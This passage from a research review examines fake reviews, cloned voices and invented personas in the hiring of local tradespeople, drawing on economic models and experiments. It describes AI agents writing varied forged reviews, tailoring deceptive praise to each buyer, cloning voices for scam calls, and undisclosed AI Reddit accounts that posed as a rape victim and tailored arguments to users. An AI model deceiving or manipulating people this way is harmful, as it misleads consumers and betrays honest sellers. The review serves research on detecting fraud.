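In *Controlling Fake Reviews* (Yasui, 2023), better sellers also forge more, but the result depends on how they pay for the forgeries. The seller refunds people who buy his product and praise it. Most of the refunded price comes back to him as revenue, so he loses only the platform's fee on the sale, which rises with his price and reputation. He therefore forges most when his quality is high but his reputation is still low. An AI agent pays no such fee on a site where people can post reviews without buying anything, so this reason for expecting better sellers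 to forge more does not apply there.

Sellers may also forge bad reviews of each other instead of good reviews of themselves. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) compares ratings on a review platform before and after changes in OpenAI's models and prices. New, more capable models were followed by more negative reviews, with the strongest effects for the largest and smallest firms, while price cuts mattered less. But the platform may have been better at removing self-praise than attacks before the researchers could see them. If the pattern is real, a lower rating would be weaker evidence than it is in the second row of the table above.

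### Forgers who hold back

In the model in *Fake Reviews* (Glazer, Herrera and Perry, 2021), reviewers can choose any mark on a continuous scale, so a forger need not give five stars. Honest reviewers report what they experienced. Forgers do not know the product's quality, want buyers to think well of it, and can post any mark for free. Buyers know what share of reviews is fake but not which ones.

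If all forgers gave the top mark, buyers would dismiss it and find a slightly lower one more convincing. Forgers therefore spread their reviews over every mark above some threshold, with more at the top, until each of these marks convinces buyers equally. In an example by Glazer and colleagues, a quarter of reviews are fake and the buyer's belief starts at 50%. A review above the threshold, whether forged or honest, can raise her belief to at most 67%. Solving their equation for other shares gives a maximum of 59% when half of reviews are fake and 51% when nine in ten are.

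Buyers thus keep learning as long as some reviews are honest, which is more hopeful than Mayzlin's result that persuasion fails without a cost of posting. But at 51% they learn very slowly. If the site offers only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, forgers cannot hide among moderate ratings, and they all post a thumbs-up.

Glazer and colleagues also find that deleting extreme reviews or merging them with others can only harm buyers, because forgers switch to whichever ratings are then most convincing and buyers lose honest information. This argument against filtering is limited because the platform in their model sees only the rating, whereas a real platform can also check when an account was opened and whether many reviews came from the same computer.

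Everyone in that model knows that fake reviews exist. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) adds naive buyers, who take every review at face value. A forger then has to compromise, because naive buyers respond most to the highest praise, while aware buyers find moderate praise more credible. Fake reviews become more glowing as the number of naive buyers grows.

Suppose that half of reviews are fake and all levels of quality are equally common, so a buyer without a review would purchase half the time. Knapp's formulas imply that if no buyers are naive, a fake review leads to a purchase 59% of the time, in line with Glazer and colleagues. If half of buyers are naive, this rises to 76%. In that market, a perfect mark raises an aware buyer's estimate of quality only from 0.50 to 0.51, but a mark of 0.76 can convince her completely.

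This also gives honest customers a reason to hold back praise. Knapp shows that reviewers who want to help others will understate very good quality, because buyers who know reviews can be faked would discount a fully truthful one. For example, a delighted customer might help an electrician more by mentioning that he arrived twenty minutes late than by writing only praise.

### Whether warning buyers helps

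The models give different answers mainly because they start with different buyers.

| Model | Who forges most | Who loses | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayzlin | The worse seller | Buyers who follow a false message | None, since buyers already know |
| Dellarocas | Whichever sellers gain more from an extra message | Often all sellers, who must spend to keep up | None, for the same reason |
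| Glazer and colleagues | A fixed share of reviewers, who do not know the quality | Buyers, who learn more slowly | None, for the same reason |
| Yasui and Yoshimoto | Better sellers | Naive buyers, while rational buyers gain | Helps if it makes naive buyers rational |
| Knapp | A fixed share of reviewers, who do not know the quality | Naive buyers most | Helps naive buyers, harms those already aware |

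The sellers' losses in the second row come from what Dellarocas calls a "rat race". When honest opinions are precise enough, sellers of every quality would be better off if nobody could forge. But buyers expect some forging and mark every seller down for it, so a seller who abstains looks worse than he is. Technology that makes forging more expensive then helps sellers more than buyers, particularly as honest reviews accumulate.

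In Knapp's model, a warning helps the buyers it reaches. It also helps naive buyers who never hear it, because forgers tone down their praise when they have more aware buyers to convince. Buyers who were already aware lose, because the fakes become harder to tell from real reviews. In the example where half of reviews are fake, a campaign that cut the naive share from 50% to 10% would reduce the success rate of fake reviews from 76% to 61%. Knapp proves that buyers as a whole gain when almost everyone or almost no one is naive, and his numerical results suggest the same for naive shares in between.

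He also finds that warning reviewers can work as well as warning buyers. If all honest reviewers learn to hold back, forgers have to do the same, and the outcome is the same as if every buyer were aware. This result holds only when there are fairly few fakes and naive buyers. If half of reviews are fake, fewer than about 17% of buyers can be naive.

Knapp contrasts his findings with a 2007 model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, in which warnings harm the buyers who remain naive. Every sender in that model is biased and knows the truth. Aware readers can work out exactly how much he exaggerates, so he loses nothing with them by exaggerating more. Only naive readers hold him back, because they might believe him so fully that they go further than even he would like. Warnings leave fewer naive readers, so he exaggerates more. This model seems to fit a tradesperson's own messages better, because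 everyone knows who sent them and what he wants. If so, the same warning might protect naive readers of reviews but harm naive recipients of personal messages.

It is also unclear who would issue the warning. Knapp points out that platforms profit from sales, and that an honest seller who accuses his competitors of cheating cannot prove that he doesn't cheat himself. Buyers who are already aware would rather keep quiet.

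Warnings could also make buyers too suspicious of real reviews. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) estimates that on Amazon, lower prices largely offset the harm from mistrust, and most losses come from buyers being misled.

### Many texts from one author

A forged review can still cost money to post even when its text is free to write, since a site can require an account tied to a real person or proof of a paid job. Where a site requires neither, forging becomes cheap, a case Mayzlin ruled out, and new identities add little to the cost. Two further assumptions become doubtful even if the total number of forgeries stays the same.

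One assumption is that reviews are independent of each other. In the earlier example, where all sellers forge half their reviews, a household that reads ten five-star reviews and treats them as independent becomes 98% sure that the electrician is good. Suppose instead that half of all electricians have an agent that writes all their reviews, while the other half have only genuine ones. Half of reviews are still forged, but after reading ten five-star reviews the household should be only 57% sure. After three it should be 63% sure, so beyond a certain number, additional five-star reviews make it less likely that the electrician is good.

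Repeated phrases used to help readers notice that reviews had the same author. An agent can give each invented customer a different house, fault and way of writing, so the household has less reason to suspect that one author wrote all ten reviews. It can also add a four-star review with a complaint about parking, which would be a good strategy in the models of Glazer and colleagues and of Knapp. Buyers in these models know how common fakes are, but a household reading about a local firm has little way of estimating that share. Glazer and colleagues leave uncertainty about it for later work.

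The other doubtful assumption is that everyone reads the same text. Knapp's forger tones down his praise because a single review has to convince both naive and aware buyers. An agent that writes to each household separately can send the highest praise to naive buyers and something more measured to the rest, if it can guess from their replies how suspicious they are. In the example where half of reviews are fake and half of buyers are naive, tailoring the messages raises the forger's success only from 76% to 79%, if personal messages are treated like reviews. Naive buyers purchase every time instead of about 96% of the time, and aware buyers about 59% of the time instead of 56%. A warning would still help the people it reached, but it would no longer give the forger a reason to tone down the praise it sends to everyone else.

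## Experiments on fake written reviews

In most of the models above, buyers know that some reviews are fake but not which ones. Several experiments have tested whether people can tell fake reviews from real ones, and others have measured how much fake reviews affect people's choices. Nearly all of this work uses reviews of household goods, so applying the results to tradespeople requires some extrapolation.

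### Telling forged reviews from real ones

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test. The researchers took 25 genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more from product descriptions. In the first of three studies, 288 adults in the United Kingdom, from a panel matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, read all 50 reviews in random order. For each one, they said whether a person or an AI had written it and how confident they were.

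Readers correctly judged whether a review was genuine or forged 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 65.8% of the genuine reviews but only 35.8% of the forged ones, because they judged about two thirds of all the reviews to be genuine. Their confidence averaged 67%, and the more confident readers were no more accurate. Practice helped a little, but accuracy levelled off at around 51.5% after about 35 reviews. Younger readers did slightly better, while familiarity with AI tools made no difference.

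In the second study, Meng and colleagues gave the same reviews to seven leading language models, three times each. None was right more than half the time, and two did considerably worse. The table compares people with four of the models.

| Judge | Genuine reviews judged genuine | Forged reviews judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.8% | 64.2% |
| o1 | 100% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 90.7% |
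| Grok-3 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 69.3% |

For a skilled judge, the first number would be much higher than the second. Grok-3 judged every review genuine, which guarantees a score of 50% when half are fake. o1, which had written the fake reviews, detected one of them in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 flagged more reviews as fake than the other models did, but most of the reviews it flagged were genuine.

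When these readers judged a review to be genuine, they were right 50.6% of the time. A household reading reviews of an electrician can therefore learn almost nothing from a feeling that a real customer wrote them.

The third study looked at which reviews people got wrong, and the star rating mattered most. As the rating rose, people recognised genuine reviews less often (a correlation of −0.72) and caught forged ones more often (0.75). Meng and colleagues call this tendency to distrust positive reviews and believe negative ones a "scepticism bias". Most of the models instead had a "veracity bias", a tendency to accept reviews as genuine, and they relied more on superficial features such as length.

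Aware buyers in the models by Glazer and colleagues and by Knapp are also wary of the highest praise, which makes sense because forgers in those models want to sell something. The same wariness could not help in this experiment, because o1 was imitating the ordinary mix of ratings. Its reviews averaged 3.9 stars, while the genuine ones averaged 4.4. On a site where most forgeries are praise, suspicious readers would probably do better than 50.8%, though they would also reject much honest praise.

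Readers who distrust praise can still be fooled by a rival's fake complaints. ConsumerAffairs' *Why do consumers fall for fake online reviews?* describes research by Yin that also found people more likely to believe negative reviews than positive ones. Yin recommends that platforms look for fake negative reviews first, and doubts that asking readers to report suspicious reviews, as Google does, will help much. If better AI models lead to more negative reviews, as *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* suggests, the increase will be in the kind of review that readers are less likely to doubt.

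These results agree with earlier work on restaurants. In *The Turing test of online reviews* (2024), Balázs Kovács compared human restaurant reviews with ones written by GPT-4. Meng and colleagues cite the paper among several studies in which people struggled to tell AI text from human text. Restaurants are closer to local services than kitchen goods are, although a meal is not a credence service.

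The 2025 experiment used only 50 reviews, and one model wrote all the forgeries. The seven models that judged the reviews were among the best in March 2025, but stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer models probably write reviews that are at least as convincing, so the result for human readers probably still holds. The result for machine judges is less certain, because newer models may judge better and the seven tested had no special training for the task.

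### What a detector's score means

Special training can make detection much more accurate. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, used six language models to write 78,000 reviews of the kinds of services and businesses that people review on Google. The reviews were positive, negative or neutral, in three writing styles and 117 tones. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to recognise machine-written text. Its F1 score was 99.98% on reviews from the same collection that were held out from training. It did worse on Reddit posts, news and film reviews from RAID, a public benchmark.

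F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that really are fake, and recall is the share of fake reviews that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. When o1 judged the reviews in the earlier experiment, the only one it flagged was a forgery, so its precision was 100%. But its recall was 1.3%, which brings its F1 down to 2.6%. F1 also depends on whether the detector is meant to find fake or genuine reviews. Grok-3, which accepted every review as genuine, has an F1 of 67% for recognising genuine reviews, while people have 57%.

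A platform that deletes flagged reviews needs to know how many of them are genuine, which depends on how common fakes are. The table is based on the assumption that a detector misclassifies genuine and fake reviews equally often.

| Mistakes on each kind | F1 if half of reviews are fake | Share of flagged reviews that are fake, if 10% of all reviews are | The same, if 1% of all reviews are |
|---|---|---|---|
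| 0.02% | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 20% | 80% | 31% | 4% |

A platform whose detector kept scoring 99.98% could delete almost everything the detector flagged without harming honest sellers. If the detector misjudged 5% of reviews and one review in ten were fake, about a third of the deleted reviews would be honest. A new electrician could lose his only review this way, and Farronato and colleagues found that a first review noticeably raises the chance of being hired.

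A test of how far the score falls on unfamiliar text is more informative if it keeps the subject the same and changes the model that writes the reviews. The lower score on RAID doesn't settle the question, since a news article is very different from a review of a garage. Schäfer and colleagues built a smaller collection that changes the model, using the same prompts with three others. There is reason for concern, because Meng and colleagues cite Kovács and others for the finding that detectors may fail when they do not know which model wrote a text.

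A detector of this kind estimates whether a machine wrote a review, but the household wants to know whether the review is true. A site that uses one may delete an honest complaint because the customer asked a chatbot to tidy it up, while a fake five-star review that the electrician's cousin wrote by hand can pass. Meng and colleagues conclude that platforms should verify purchases instead of analyzing the text, and they note that hidden watermarks do not yet work on texts as short as reviews. Amazon has a record of each sale, but a review site has none when the household finds the electrician there and pays him directly.

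### How forgeries change choices

Undetected fake reviews matter mainly if they affect what people choose. To measure this effect, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, built a mock shop resembling Amazon and invited 10,000 UK adults to use it. The consumer organisation Which? funded the work, and its product tests supplied the measure of quality.

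Each participant picked a type of product (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners) and saw five models at the same price. Which? had rated one a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the other three in between. Participants did not see these ratings, but they could read the product pages before choosing. A few, selected at random, received the product they had chosen, which gave all participants some reason to choose carefully.

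The researchers randomly divided the shoppers into six groups. One saw only ratings and reviews that broadly matched the test results. The other five saw a false average of 4.8 stars for the worst product, and most of them also saw forged reviews. The experiment ran in February 2020, before ChatGPT, and the forged reviews were lightly edited from suspicious reviews on Amazon. The table gives the results for five of the groups.

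| What shoppers saw for the worst product | Chose the worst | Chose a middling one | Chose the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgeries | 10.5% | 61.2% | 28.3% |
| False stars | 16.3% | 57.1% | 26.7% |
| False stars and forged text | 23.1% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
| False stars and clumsy forged text | 21.5% | 54.5% | 24.0% |
| False stars, forged text and a platform endorsement | 24.8% | 50.6% | 24.7% |

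Fake star ratings and fake review text together more than doubled the share of shoppers who chose the worst product, misleading about 13 in every 100 into choosing it.

To estimate the harm in money, Akesson and colleagues gave a separate sample of 1,000 people the test results and asked what they would pay for each product. A random price then decided whether a winner got the product or kept the money, so people had no reason to misstate their valuations. On average, they valued the best vacuum cleaner at £132 and the worst at £36. Applying such valuations to the choices in the mock shop gives a loss of about £7 per shopper, or 12% of spending.

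The clumsy fake reviews worked almost as well as the smoother ones, even though some described a face cream instead of the product and others admitted that the seller had offered money or a gift. Shoppers who were shown the clumsy reviews were a little less likely to say they had read the reviews, so some may have looked only at the stars. If text this bad can sell a poor vacuum cleaner, AI may help forgers more by producing many reviews cheaply than by writing fluently.

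Some features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be on a real site. The false rating also moved the worst product up the search page, which alone would have attracted some shoppers. The forged reviews replaced the honest ones on the product page, whereas a forger on a real site can usually only add to the existing reviews. The stakes were also low, though 60% of participants said they had spent as much time as they normally would.

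People who said they did not trust reviews lost 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 cents for those who did. Frequent online shoppers were misled more often than infrequent ones. The effect was slightly larger for vacuum cleaners than for headphones, so people did not take more care with expensive products.

The sixth group saw everything the fifth saw, plus a banner warning that some reviews might be fake, with tips for spotting them. The share choosing the worst product fell by 23%, from about 25% to 19%. These shoppers moved to middling products rather than the best one, and the warning undid about 44% of the financial harm. The warning worked about equally well for people of different incomes and levels of education.

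It is doubtful whether the same banner would work as well now. It told people to read the comments and not rely on stars alone, which was sensible when forged comments were often easy to spot. Meng's readers could not tell forged comments from real ones even when they were looking for forgeries. The forgers in the banner experiment also could not respond to the warning, whereas those in Knapp's model tone down their praise once more buyers are aware of fakes. But shoppers who saw the banner also paid more attention to the brand, which does not depend on spotting fakes.

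### When false praise backfires

A George Mason University study seems to show the opposite. It suggests that businesses using fake praise can damage their reputations and lose consumers' trust, according to Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026). But the study examined businesses that the review site Yelp had publicly accused. When Yelp suspects a business of manipulating its reviews, it puts a prominent "Consumer Alert" on the business's page, usually for about 90 days.

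The two results are compatible because only Yelp told customers which business had fake reviews. Forging worked in the mock shop, where shoppers got no such warning, but businesses named on Yelp lost customers' trust. Whether a seller gains overall depends on how likely he is to be caught. If forged praise would earn an electrician 600 and an alert would cost him 3,000, forging pays only if the chance of an alert is below 20%. He may also escape the alert by changing his firm's name, as plumbers in McDevitt's study did when complaints mounted.

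*How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, 2026) supports this reading. It studied 4,963 businesses that received the same kind of alert between 2012 and 2023, and their ratings fell immediately afterward. Movers and car dealers were among the most common types, so the drop in ratings affects at least some local services. Yelp's stated grounds for an alert include several positive reviews from one internet address and offers of payment for reviews. Better writing does not remove this evidence of how someone obtained the reviews.

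When Yelp issues an alert about fake reviews, it removes them from the business's average rating, so the remaining rating should already be more accurate. *Red Flag! The Consequences of Alerting Consumer to Fake Reviews* argues that consumers can still overcorrect, marking a business down by more than the fake reviews had raised it. That may be fair punishment for a business that cheated, but it would also hurt an honest one that was accused by mistake or whose rival had posted the praise to get it into trouble.

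Watson and colleagues found that consumers thought better of a platform's integrity when it issued alerts, and that people who reviewed an accused business went on to write better reviews of others. INFORMS's *New Research Says Displaying Fake Reviews Increases Consumer Trust in Review Platforms* describes a similar finding by Beibei Li of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues. People trusted a site more when it displayed suspected fakes alongside other reviews than when it silently removed them.

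### Local firms and the people who know them

None of these experiments asked anyone to hire a tradesperson. In the mock shop, all five products cost the same and independent tests had established which was best, whereas a household must compare electricians whose prices differ and whose work no one has tested. The shoppers also had to choose a product, and Akesson and colleagues regret that they could not see whether fake reviews put people off buying altogether. A household that distrusts the reviews can delay the repair or ask a neighbour.

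Local firms also tend to have fewer reviews than popular products, which makes their ratings easier to inflate with fake reviews. If the average rating is 4.0, ten forged five-star reviews raise it to 4.33 for a firm with 20 reviews, but only to 4.005 for a product with 2,000.

On the other hand, some people who read a local firm's reviews already know its work. Akesson and colleagues tested strangers to the products, but their theoretical model gives some idea of the difference. Suppose a reader believes that a share m of a firm's real customers would rate it well, with variance V around that estimate, and that any given review is genuine with probability q. Fake reviews are always positive. A positive review then raises her estimate by

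qV / (qm + 1 − q).

If q and m are both one half, a reader who knows nothing about the firm and considers every value of m equally likely has a V of 1/12, and one positive review raises her estimate from 50% to 55.6%. If she had first seen 18 of the electrician's jobs, nine good and nine bad, V would be about 0.012, and the same review would raise her estimate only to 50.8%.

Few neighbours have seen 18 jobs by one electrician, and for a credence service they may have misjudged the ones they saw. The formula also assumes that good and bad firms are equally likely to forge reviews, and praise is weaker evidence if bad firms forge them more often. Either way, the protection comes from knowledge she had before opening the review site, and a household new to the area doesn't have that knowledge.

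## Experiments on cloned voices and invented personas

A long-standing customer also knows what her electrician sounds like, which a stranger can't learn from reviews. A forger needs a recording to copy his voice, and a voicemail greeting or a video on the firm's website may be enough. When the forger calls using the copy, the customer may notice that the voice doesn't sound like the electrician's or that it doesn't sound human. Most experiments have tested whether people can detect these differences in strangers' voices.

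### Strangers' voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 Americans from their responses to two prompts. In the first of two studies, 304 listeners, who had not been told that some voices might be artificial, heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The table shows how often they judged the speaker to be the same.

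| Pair of clips | Median listener | Middle half of listeners |
|---|---|---|
| One person, both clips real | 100% | 86–100% |
| One person, one clip cloned | 83% | 69–100% |
| Two different people | 11% | 0–22% |

The different people in the last row had similar voices, and these listeners could still tell them apart, but they couldn't reliably tell a person's voice from a clone of it.

Suppose one in ten callers who claim to be the household's old electrician is an impostor. If the impostor only has a similar voice, a listener with the median rates who recognises the caller can lower her suspicion from 10% to 1.2%. If he uses a clone, she can lower it only to 8.5%, so recognising the voice barely helps. She may be less accurate than Barrington's listeners, who had heard the real voice seconds earlier, because she may have to remember it from last year.

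In the second study, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. They were more accurate on longer clips, and most clips lasted only a few seconds, so people might find it easier to detect a clone over a whole phone call.

Mistaking real voices for clones would hurt honest tradespeople. Customers with these abilities who hung up whenever a voice seemed artificial would hang up on about a third of genuine callers. If 5% of calls used clones, 91% of the callers they hung up on would be genuine.

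Researchers have found that people judge some AI-generated faces to be human more often than real faces. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same effect in speech. Fifty listeners rated 40 human voices and 40 clones of them. The clones sounded as real as the human voices but no more so. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both kinds of recording, and with them some clues that a listener on the phone might use.

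In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether listeners could tell human voices from artificial ones in the openings of scam calls. Two people and two artificial voices delivered the same scripts, which lasted ten to fifteen seconds and included "uh" and "um". The 22 listeners classified 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly. Most listeners mistook six of the eight artificial clips for human and five of the eight human clips for artificial.

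With so few voices, accuracy below 50% is weak evidence that people would do better by reversing their answers. The human speakers were also reading scripted hesitations aloud, which may have made them sound artificial. The artificial voices were stock voices from a speech service, so the experiment shows that listeners struggled to recognise a machine but did not test whether they could recognise a copy of someone's voice.

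Larger studies give higher figures. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on speech from 138 systems. Listeners were right 75% to 77% of the time for the easiest types of system, but only 61% to 66% for commercial systems and those built like language models, which a forger would presumably choose. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies and found that many reported accuracy between 60% and 80%, and that the choice of system could change the average by up to 20 points.

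It is unclear how much practice helps. Choong's listeners improved over successive rounds, but in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech without making their judgments more accurate.

Recognising a machine may not protect people much. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), 4,100 American adults heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that up to 36% of participants would or might have fallen for the scam. The best predictor was how persuasive they found the caller, regardless of whether they thought it was a person or an AI. These are survey answers, and some people might act differently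 on a real call.

*Digital Lyrebirds* likewise reports that cloned voices made people more trusting, with no evidence that disclosing the use of AI weakened the effect. This matters for the duty to disclose artificial voices that some lawmakers favour, because a customer may know she is talking to a machine and still believe that her electrician set it up.

### Voices people know

In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated real and cloned samples of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, rated the same voices.

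Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the real recordings, while people who knew the speaker rated the clones lower, or at best the same, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning systems smooth out accents and habits of speech, bringing voices closer to a norm that strangers like. This smoothing would also remove some of what makes the voice sound like the speaker to people who know him.

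If this also holds for tradespeople, a clone of the electrician might win over new customers more easily than he would, but put off people who know him. However, participants rated their impressions and did not have to decide whether a voice was genuine, so a friend who finds a clone slightly less trustworthy may still never doubt who is speaking. Friends also rated a clone higher the more it sounded to them like the original, so better cloning should reduce their resistance.

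*You Creep! It Really Worked!* comes much closer to a real attack. Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025) recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. In each pair, one person lent a voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call that used the cloned voice and appeared to come from the first person's number. The researchers describe this combination as highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. They interpreted participants' accounts, and seven recipients are too few for a success rate to mean much. The design also can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number.

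The participants thought the scam would work particularly well in a family emergency, and saw no immediate defence except a codeword agreed in advance. Few people have a codeword with their electrician, but a customer could ask him what he found behind the cooker last spring, which works unless the forger has his customer files. She could also ring the electrician back on his usual number. This works even if the forger's call displayed that number, because the forger does not receive calls to it.

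These results don't settle whether knowing a voice helps people detect a copy. Four other studies are relevant, though most used public figures.

In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), participants heard two samples and said whether they came from the same person. When one was a clone of someone unfamiliar, or of someone they had heard only in a short clip, about half answered "yes" or "not sure", compared with 20% for famous speakers. Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor's voice in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021). In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (2025), López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues asked 28 Spanish listeners about clips of Spanish celebrities and whether they knew each voice. Hope McVean's preliminary findings in CREST's *Synthetic Celebs, Fabricated Family* compare Donald Trump with Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following.

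| Study | Voice better known | Voice less known or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| *Hello, It's Me* | 20% fooled or unsure | About 50% fooled or unsure |
| Barnekow and colleagues | Up to 63% detected the clone | 27% detected it |
| López-Jareño and colleagues | 76.7% of answers correct | 73.9% correct |
| McVean | 63% of AI samples identified | About 73% identified |

The professor's case most resembles a tradesperson's, because some of the listeners had dealt with him in person. Students who knew his voice well detected the clone more often than most participants did. In the largest group, 27% detected it, but about two thirds of that group did not know him. Barnekow and colleagues point out, however, that the students were also young, worked with computers and may have tried harder. Gohsen and colleagues describe the professor as familiar to the participants. That makes the overall detection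 rate of 37% look as if familiarity did not help, but many of the participants had never heard him.

The two studies that found an advantage from familiarity date from 2021. Better cloning may have since removed that advantage, but the later results are weak evidence of this. The difference between 76.7% and 73.9% was not statistically significant, and 28 listeners are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. McVean compared two different speakers, so one clone may have been better than the other.

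McVean's explanation is still worth taking seriously. Some listeners judged the clip by whether it fitted their opinion of Trump, and one decided the voice must be real because the speaker was an "idiot". A customer could make the same mistake with her electrician. If he always complains about the previous owner's wiring, a caller who does the same will seem genuine, and an AI agent can learn that habit from a few of his messages.

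### Why a weak tie is easier to forge

*Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect people to recognize the voices of those close to them more accurately than less familiar voices. Each of 26 participants learned to tell the voice of a friend or partner from a voice they had heard only in the laboratory. The researchers briefly introduced a third voice before the final test. Participants then sorted new clips of spontaneous speech by speaker while a scanner recorded their brain activity. They identified the friend or partner 98.9% of the time, the laboratory voice 87.6% and the new voice 85.4%.

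Several rounds of training had given them hardly any advantage over a voice they had just heard for the first time. Brain responses also varied more between clips of the friend's voice than between clips of the other voices. Kanber and colleagues take this as a sign of a more detailed memory, formed by hearing someone say many things in many circumstances. A partner knows how someone sounds when he is tired, joking or trying to hide bad news, but a voicemail greeting contains little of the information needed to clone these ways of speaking.

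All the voices in that experiment were real, but the same ability could help a forger. Someone who can recognise a friend through a cold, a bad line or a bad mood has learned to accept a wide range of sounds as the same person, so she might blame a cold for an odd note in a cloned voice. Whether a close tie protects her depends on how she treats a small error, as a reason for doubt or as one more way her friend can sound, and Kanber's results do not show which is more likely.

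Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, used actual voice clones to study weaker ties. They had an animated character speak in a lecturer's cloned voice to 17 of the lecturer's students, and in an online content creator's cloned voice to 65 followers. Participants first rated the real person from memory, then rated the character twice, once with the familiar voice and once with an unfamiliar one.

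Many followers commented that they recognised the creator's voice. But the character's ratings for trust, likability and competence were no closer to the creator's when it used that voice than when it used a stranger's. The students' ratings did move closer for likability and agreeableness, though with 17 people and many comparisons this could be chance.

This is mildly reassuring about weak ties, because recognising a voice did not automatically transfer the person's good reputation to the character. But the voice came from a stiff animated face that many participants found distracting, and the freely available cloning tools may be less convincing than the best commercial ones. Nobody claimed that the character was the lecturer, either. A caller who says he is the electrician makes a simpler claim, and the customer sees no face that might distract her.

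A regular customer probably knows a tradesperson's voice less like the partner's voice and more like the laboratory voice. If an electrician has visited six times and talked for ten minutes each time, the customer has heard him for an hour, mostly about wiring. Someone who talks to her partner for an hour a day hears 365 times as much in a year, on every subject. Customers know some voices better than the electrician's and others less well. The voice of a carer who comes each morning is much closer in familiarity to a partner's, while that of a mechanic who sees the same car once a year may be little more familiar than a voice on the radio.

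Neighbours who recommend tradespeople are often weak ties too. In the earlier example from Karlan and colleagues' model, the household trusted its neighbour for 500. Suppose that a clone of a neighbour succeeds half the time and a clone of a close friend 20% of the time, roughly as in *Hello, It's Me*. Imitating the neighbour would then earn a forger 250 on average, and imitating the friend would earn more only if the household trusted the friend for more than 1,250. These success rates are only illustrative, since they come from famous voices and include people who were unsure. But they suggest that the acquaintances whom Granovetter considers the best source for scarce services may also be the best for a forger to impersonate.

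### Voices that belong to nobody

An invented neighbour has no real voice to compare with hers, so her operator can choose whichever voice works best. University of Cincinnati's *How scammers can persuade you with AI* (2026) points to research by Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor, showing that similarity between voices makes sales pitches and phone scams more persuasive. An interview in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* describes research of this kind, in which researchers measured how closely the voices of entrepreneurs on the television programme *Shark Tank* resembled those of the investors they were pitching to. The researchers could not record investors on the fundraising site Kickstarter, so they measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to the average human voice, which may sound familiar to everyone.

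People with similar voices may also share a region or a class, which could account for some of the effect in a television studio. A forger who generates a voice does not need to know which of these matters, because he can give his persona the household's own accent. Call staff who posed as locals had to imitate the accent themselves.

### Invented people in writing

The best-known test of invented people took place on Reddit's r/changemyview forum, where users post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-operated accounts join these discussions without telling anyone. Some accounts claimed to be people such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age,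 sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

The researchers measured persuasion by counting deltas, which the forum's users award to comments that change their views. According to a draft summary that became public, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of ordinary human comments. The researchers informed the forum's moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told users in April. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish the work.

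The moderators objected that users had not agreed to take part, that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and that an AI had posed as a victim of sexual violence to people who might have suffered it themselves. The researchers replied that telling users would have spoiled the test, and that, to prevent harm, they had read every comment before it was posted. People do behave differently when they know they are being tested, which weakens most of the voice experiments, but this does not address the objection about consent. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

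The results are weaker evidence about invented neighbours than the publicity suggested. A delta records that an argument changed someone's mind, and nothing made public separates the effect of the false biographies from that of the arguments. A reader can weigh an argument about tax policy without caring who wrote it, but a recommendation for an electrician, such as "He did our fuse board in an afternoon", contains almost no argument and is useful only if a real customer wrote it.

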